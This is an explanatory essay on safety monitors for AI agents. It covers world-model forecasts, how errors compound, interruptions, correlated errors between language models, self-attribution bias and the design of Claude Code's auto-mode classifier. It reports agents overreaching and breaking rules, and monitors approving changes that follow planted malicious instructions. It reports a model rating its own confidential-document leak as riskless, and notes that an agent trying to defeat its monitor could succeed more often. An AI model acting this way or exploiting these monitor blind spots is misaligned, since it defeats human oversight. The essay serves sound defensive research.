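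Recall usually fell as the models looked further ahead. On digital work, Qwen3.5-27B had lower recall at every later horizon than for the next action, whichever rules it had and whether or not it worked through the intermediate steps. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, kept a fairly stable recall when it judged the later action directly, and in some of the household tests, recall recovered at the later horizons.

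Part of the decline comes from the difficulty of the test. To judge the sixth action, a model must predict both what the agent will do before then and what those actions will change. Auto GCAS has an easier problem because it predicts only its own recovery. The scoring also counts a violation predicted one action too early as both a false alarm and a miss, though such a forecast could still be useful to a monitor that only needs to detect that a violation is coming.

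### How errors build up

A world model that forecasts one action at a time uses each predicted state as the starting point for the next prediction. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all six steps are right is

0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74

If each forecast has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that 20 forecasts in a row are all right is 36%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. It concludes that long runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers can't yet reliably predict which. An error in an early forecast can make later ones wrong too, while an error about something irrelevant may do no harm. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reports that several techniques reduce the build-up of errors,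 but none eliminates it.

*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how forecasts about a simulated company become less accurate further ahead. Models forecast figures such as the company's cash and number of subscribers, and were scored out of 100. A model that forecast one step at a time scored 92.5 for the next step and 70.3 for the tenth. Assuming that nothing would change scored 90.1 and 59.2 for the same steps. A high score one step ahead therefore shows little skill, because so little changes in one step.

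Their own method lists the changes that each action will cause in a single prediction, and ordinary code then applies those changes to a description of the company. The model does not have to rewrite unchanged facts or read its own predicted states back in. The method scored 93.8 for the next step and 81.7 for the tenth.

In a test that matters more for a safety monitor, Wang and colleagues started from the same company history and followed different strategies, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting. The two simpler models, which worked directly from the history, were worse at matching each strategy to its outcome than a statistical forecaster that did not use the strategy. A monitor with such a model could not determine which of two proposed actions to block, even if its forecasts were close to the truth on average. The new method did respond to the strategy, but only slightly, and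 the researchers have not tested whether it helps an agent act better.

### Where text-based world models are reliable

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict the next state in five text environments. They then let agents work inside four of these world models and replayed the agents' actions in the real environments. The table gives the results for a model based on Qwen2.5-7B. In the last column, 100% would mean the replayed actions succeeded as often as an agent working directly in the real environment.

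| Environment | Next state exactly right | Relative success of replayed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 99.9% | 96% |
| Science experiments | 98.6% | 91% |
| Text adventure games | 70.6% | 92% |
| Online shop | 79.1% | 67% |
| Calls to varied software tools | 48.9% | Not tested |

The figure for adventure games is low partly because the scoring counts a correct state as wrong if the wording differs. The replayed actions worked well in those games but often failed in the shop, because the model could not invent realistic results for every search.

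The environments where predictions are reliable have a limited number of objects and fixed rules. A company's servers are more like the environments in the last two rows of the table. A general model without special training predicts less accurately still. Even with three examples to follow, Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly predicted 77% of the household states but none of the software tools' replies.

The problem shrank when Li and colleagues gave the shop model real search results to start from. The relative success of one agent's replayed actions rose from 56% to nearly 100%. This suggests that a monitor checking an agent's plan to delete a folder should first look up which programs read the folder, and use the world model only for what it can't look up.

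The world models were also less reliable for agents that behaved differently from those in the training data. In the science environment, training on runs by four different agents instead of one raised the relative success of GPT-4o-mini's replayed actions from 49% to 81%. A monitor trained only on competent agents may therefore be least accurate when an agent starts behaving oddly and accurate forecasts matter most.

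### Deliberately wrong forecasts

If agents become safer because they understand the forecasts, false forecasts should make them less safe. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the feedback from the binding check on digital work. In one version, the agent received an irrelevant text instead of an explanation. In another, they inverted the forecast, so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous. They also replaced the forecast with the result of running the action in a sandbox copy. These are the scores for Qwen:

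| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Real forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Inverted forecasts produced the highest safety score, but they also stopped the agent from doing most of its work, which left it few chances to break rules. Gemini reached a perfect safety score of 100 with inverted forecasts, but its completion score was 4.7. A high safety score can therefore come from a monitor that makes the agent useless. By the rough correction used earlier, Qwen lost 72 safety points per 100 points of completion with inverted forecasts, compared with 18 with real ones.

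Zhao and colleagues replaced only the explanation with irrelevant text. The world model's original judgement of whether the action was risky still determined what the monitor blocked. Their conclusion that safety gains do not depend on faithful use of the forecast is therefore too broad. For Qwen, the blocks seem to have produced the safety gain, while the explanation helped the agent find another way to finish the task. For Gemini, however, irrelevant text lowered both scores.

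### Why checking each action was not enough

The sandbox result describes what an action actually does in the copy, so it should be more reliable than a forecast. Gemini's safety score was 82.4 with the sandbox result, compared with 72.2 with the real forecast, and its completion was slightly higher too. For Qwen and GLM, safety was about the same with either, so wrong predictions about single actions were probably not the main cause of their remaining violations.

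A sandbox can detect only the violations that its safety checks cover. It also tests one action at a time, and an action that breaks no rule can still leave the agent without a safe way to finish. The proof behind runtime assurance requires that a trusted fallback can still reach safety after the action, a stronger condition that the sandbox does not test.

One household run with ordinary forecasts shows how a monitor can block a dangerous action and later allow it. The agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The monitor blocked the action and advised the agent to switch off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, although its output included the fact that the strip was still on. The monitor allowed the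 action, and the run failed both its safety check and its task.

The monitor had correctly identified the hazard and the agent had tried to follow its advice, but the advice was impossible to carry out. The second forecast should have been at least as cautious as the first, since nothing had made the pouring safer. A monitor could avoid this error by recording why it blocked an action and continuing to block it until that reason no longer applied.

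### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

When forecasts were optional, the four agents consulted the world model in 25% to 47% of digital runs and in no more than 16% of household runs. In digital runs, they usually changed their next action after a forecast, but the recorded rate of correcting an unsafe action was only 0% to 20%. In three traced runs, the agent had already prepared an action and took a forecast of zero risk as confirmation, and the benchmark recorded a violation in two of them. These agents accepted reassurance too readily, which is a different problem from pilots dismissing correct warnings, as some have done.

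Even perfect forecasts may not help an agent that uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks included simple games, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm. GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of the tasks, and its average success rate rose from 47% to 48%. GPT-5-mini also improved slightly. Six of the other seven did worse, and one did not change. Llama 4 Maverick used the copy in nearly every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%.

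Qian and colleagues found that agents often got stuck replanning after each simulation without making progress. On a separate set of questions about images, some models used a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. Agents also tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several options would have been more informative.

Forcing agents to simulate before acting lowered performance further. But the published procedure counts each simulation as one of the agent's limited number of turns, so simulating more leaves fewer turns for real moves, which may explain part of the loss. The models are also old by late 2026, though the newer agents in the study by Zhao and colleagues consulted a forecast just as rarely on household tasks.

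### When an interruption does more harm than good

An accurate alarm can also make an agent worse at its task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent would fail. About 94% of the time, it rated a failing example as more likely to fail than a successful one. Yet when its alarms interrupted an agent based on MiniMax-M2.1, the agent's success rate on a set of research questions fell from 64% to below 40%.

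An interruption can rescue a run that was going to fail, but it can also spoil one that was going to succeed. Let p be the share of runs that fail without interruptions, r the share of those that the monitor rescues, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

The monitor helps only if the agent's failure rate, p, is greater than d / (r + d), where r is the share of failing runs the monitor rescues and d is the share of successful runs it spoils. In a pilot test on household tasks, the monitor rescued 12% of failing runs and spoiled 56% of successful ones, so it would help only an agent that failed more than 82% of the time. The agent in the test failed 89% of the time, and the monitor helped it slightly. The same monitor would harm a competent agent if r and d stayed close to their values in the pilot.

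Better predictions would not have helped much. Vasudev and colleagues calculated that on the research questions, interrupting only the runs that would otherwise have failed would have raised success by 4 to 8 percentage points. More detailed warnings did not reliably help either. They raised one agent's success rate from 50% to 54% and lowered MiniMax's from 37% to 25%.

These experiments concern failed tasks. Interrupting a failing task rescues it only if the agent then finds a better approach, whereas a safety monitor can prevent a harmful deletion just by stopping the command, even if the agent never finishes the job. The formula still describes the work lost to interruptions, but it leaves out the harm that a block prevents.

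### Reasons to keep developing look-ahead

The binding check's gains on digital work are the best argument for continuing. All four agents broke fewer rules or less serious ones, and one did so without completing less work. Replacing forecasts with sandbox results improved the Gemini agent's safety by another 10 points, which suggests that better information about consequences can help at least some agents.

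It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from foresight. Any block makes the agent stop and reconsider, and that alone might prevent some violations. A fair test would include a monitor that blocks equally often but at random. Vasudev and colleagues ran such a test on one agent. The agent succeeded on 57% of tasks without interruptions, 51% with the trained monitor and 49% with random interruptions at the same rate, so the monitor's predictions added very little. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, recommends judging an alarm by whether the response it triggers fixes the problem, and comparing responses over equal numbers of attempts. Nobody has yet compared the binding safety check with random blocking.

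Forecasts may be most useful just before an action that the agent can't undo. In the online shop, Li and colleagues let agents consult the world model before paying, because a wrong purchase ended the task. An agent paid only if the model predicted success, and otherwise kept shopping. With up to two checks, the success rate rose for all seven agents, by 1 to 16 percentage points. Allowing more checks did not reliably raise it further.

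This worked even though the shop was one of the environments where long forecasts were unreliable. The model had to predict the result of only one action, from a history of real search results, so its errors had little chance to build up. The agent also had a safe alternative, which was to keep looking. For the agent with the full disk, the equivalent would be a single forecast before it deletes the folder and none while it is only listing files.

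## Is one AI model an independent check on another?

One AI model is only a partly independent check on another. Language models often make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them, and a model can be more lenient towards an action that appears to be its own. A second model still catches many errors, but developers who multiply the two models' error rates will underestimate how often both are wrong.

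Take an agent that makes a harmful error in 1% of its actions, and a monitor that misses 10% of harmful actions in a standard test. Harm gets through in 0.1% of actions only if the monitor does as well on this agent's own errors. In general:

harm that gets through = agent's error rate × share of this agent's errors that the monitor misses

If the monitor misses 60% of this agent's errors, harm gets through in 0.6% of actions, six times as often. That could happen if five in nine of the agent's errors come from blind spots that the monitor shares completely, and the monitor misses 10% of the rest. Adding more monitors with the same blind spots then achieves very little:

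| Number of monitors | Harm that gets through, independent errors | Harm that gets through, shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.56% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.556% |

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the answer most of the programs give. The method can be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

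*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

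The programs were reliable; six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 of the million tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together in two of those tests.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, assuming the result would be the same, but it can differ when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but tested for only one of the two angles that a line can produce. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared failures involved programs from both universities, which are 3,000 miles apart. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others,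 so people make mistakes in the same places.

The main critic was Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of the method. He and some of his former students objected that the programs were small, the programmers were students and the development process was too casual. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes such a process, with rules that isolate the teams and requirements that make their programs differ.

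In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates were available. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether failures were independent. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test this on 20 other programs and also found that failures were not independent. The objection about size is fair, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied. But the critics had no measurements showing that a better process makes failures independent.

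The reply also contains good evidence in favour of using several programs. It compares the average failure rate of one program with that of three programs that vote:

| Experiment | One program | Three programs voting |
|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| NASA | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| Kelly, a former student of Avizienis | 27% | 20% |

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting cut the failure rate to about a seventeenth, or 40 failures per million tests. The rate would have been only about one per million if the programs had failed independently. Kelly's programs gained much less from voting, possibly because the test cases were chosen to be difficult. So partial independence can be very valuable or nearly worthless, and the number of programs is not enough to tell which.

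Testing cannot always settle the question either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when failures must be extremely rare. By the rule of three, it would take three billion trials without a joint failure to show that the joint failure rate is probably below one in a billion. Developers of AI agents usually have less demanding targets, so they can test the agent and its monitor together. If no harm gets through in 3,000 actions, the true rate is probably below 0.1%, whether or not the two fail independently.

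### Do language models share mistakes?

According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program because language models have made code so cheap to produce. Whether the models fail independently matters for those programs as well as for monitors.

In the largest comparison of models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

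Using a different company's model helped only a little. On the first set, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than otherwise similar models from different companies. Accuracy mattered more, with predicted agreement rising from 60% to 74% if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two accurate models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Even so, a developer who picks the two best models available may get two with unusually similar errors.

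A different company's name does not guarantee a different model, either. One model from Google and one from Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on most of the questions the vote got wrong, some model had chosen the correct answer but was outvoted.

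A monitor made of 15 models could let any one of them block an action, instead of requiring a majority vote. A harmful action would then get through only if all 15 missed it, but the monitor would also block harmless actions more often. If each model independently flagged 0.4% of harmless actions, together they would block 5.8% of them.

Developers can also choose models that differ from each other. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) studied 38 models from 20 providers. They measured how well two models' responses to the same prompt compressed together, since texts with similar structure compress better as a pair. They corrected for the length of the responses and the characters used in them.

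On ten sets of test questions, pairs of models with less similar responses shared somewhat fewer wrong answers. Groups of five models chosen for their dissimilar responses gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. This reduction of about one wrong answer in ten is useful, but the models are still far from independent. Tieman and Markou suggest that the models are too alike for selection to reduce errors much further.

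None of these figures measures how often a monitor would miss a hazard. The models were answering exam questions, whereas a monitor judges an action an agent has already proposed, which can be easier. For example, a model that would have picked the wrong folder to delete might still notice, when asked, that the folder has no backup.

### Leniency towards familiar work

When one model marks another's answers, the marks are too high if the two share mistakes, because the judging model accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models that were less accurate than they were, especially models from the same company.

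In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges favor models similar to themselves even after accounting for accuracy. Nine judges marked written answers from a range of models without an answer key. One judge, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B 67%, though the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, every judge still gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to its own. The correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

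A model can also be lenient because of where an action appears in the conversation. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. The action appeared either in a new conversation or as the model's own earlier output, which the model then rated in a follow-up.

In a new conversation, given one working and one failing example of its own code, GPT-5 would rate the working code higher 99% of the time. When it wrote and rated the code in the same reply, this fell to 89%, mainly because it rated the failing code more generously. In another test, a monitor was five times as likely to approve a code change that followed planted malicious instructions when the change appeared to be its own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10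 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and letting it reason for longer did not reliably help. The remedy is to start a new conversation for the check. The tests were short and simple, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a long task.

A developer could easily overlook this bias. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 99% when rating GPT-5's code, even in the formats that had made GPT-5 lenient. Testing a self-checking agent on another model's actions would therefore make it look better than it is, just as the standard test in the opening example hides a 60% miss rate.

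GPT-5's 99% also shows that a model can catch its own mistakes, since it wrote the failing code and still recognised most of it as failing. That is encouraging for monitors, although here the code and the task description contained what GPT-5 needed to find the fault.

### Making the monitor different

A developer can make a monitor more independent by changing the model, its inputs, its task, or whether it uses a model at all. For the agent that wants to delete a folder to free disk space, these changes might look like this:

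| What differs | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Another company's model reviews the deletion | Both models assume that an old folder is unused |
| The inputs | The monitor reads the request and the command, but not the agent's explanation | The monitor lacks facts that the agent found |
| The task | The monitor judges only whether anyone could undo the deletion | It ignores harm that happens before anyone restores the folder |
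| The method | An ordinary program blocks the deletion unless it finds a recent backup | It blocks harmless deletions, and covers only hazards that someone anticipated |

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode is itself a Claude model, but it does not receive the agent's explanations or the results of its tool calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. If an agent wrongly concludes that a user approved a deletion, it will probably write that down, and a classifier that read it might make the same mistake. Anthropic removes the tool results mainly because web pages and files can contain planted instructions.

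In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. Anthropic does not report by how much, and it had only 52 real cases of overreach, so a small difference could be due to chance. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The restriction also deprives the classifier of useful context. If the agent cancels a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. If a search had shown the agent that the invoice service reads the folder, the classifier would not receive that result either. OpenAI's reviewer for Codex does read the relevant results. This gives it more facts but also exposes it to whatever misled the agent.

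Claude Code's agent and classifier still share one important input, the user's messages. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier misjudged what those messages authorised, so hiding the agent's explanations would not have prevented them.

Giving a monitor a different task from the system it checks can help even if both use the same kind of technology. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car whose main system and separate safety system both use machine learning. The main system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The safety system does not identify objects, so it cannot mistake a solid object for a cardboard box. It treats the object as an obstruction and changes lanes. Similarly, a monitor that judges only whether an AI agent's action can be undone would avoid some of the agent's mistakes about whether the action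 is a good idea.

An ordinary program that looks for a backup is more independent than a second AI model because it does not interpret anything, so a persuasive explanation or a mistaken belief about the folder will not change its result. It can still be wrong, for example if the backup is on the volume that the agent is about to delete, as at PocketOS.

### Two Claudes and a radar

henryaj, in *You've got it*, a blog post by a developer who uses auto mode, objects that one Claude model checking another is "tempting fate". Radar that follows the terrain is a different kind of thing from a pilot, and a defibrillator is a different kind of thing from a cardiologist. Two Claude models have overlapping training and the same idea of good work, so they may overlook the same problem.

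The comparison with terrain warnings shows a weakness in using one language model to check another. The captain at Mount Salak believed that the land below was flat, but that belief could not affect the terrain database. Two language models can learn the same false belief from their training data before either reads the task. Terrain warning systems are not completely independent of the crew either, since both may use the same source of position data. But engineers can find that shared input on a wiring diagram, whereas nobody can list the beliefs that two language models share.

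However, the objection does not show that the second Claude is useless. Knight and Leveson's programs were all the same kind of thing, and voting still removed most of their failures. Auto mode's classifier caught 83% of the real overreach in Anthropic's test. Claude agents had made those mistakes, so the figure already reflects many shared blind spots. It leaves out overreach that no person noticed, where the most persistent shared blind spots would be.

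Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diverse components make a system more reliable, but they say nobody can tell by how much in a particular case. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million if their failures were independent, but some situations are hard for any system to interpret, so both may fail at once. Collecting more examples does not solve this, because unusual situations keep turning up. They conclude that adding a diverse second system probably makes the overall system much safer but does not give engineers much more confidence about how safe it is.

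They therefore recommend using diversity as one layer of several, as nuclear power stations do. A control system runs the reactor, a limitation system steps in if the reactor starts to leave its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to meet the strictest safety standard. The limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

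An AI agent could have similar layers. A second language model would review the agent's actions and stop many of the bad ones. Behind it, simple programs would enforce a few strict limits, such as no deletion without a separate backup. Even a second model that missed 60% of the agent's errors would stop the other 40% before they reached those limits. For harm that the limits do not cover, such as a misleading email to a customer, the second model would still be the last check.

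All these measurements concern accidental errors, and an agent that was trying to defeat its monitor could do so more often than they suggest.
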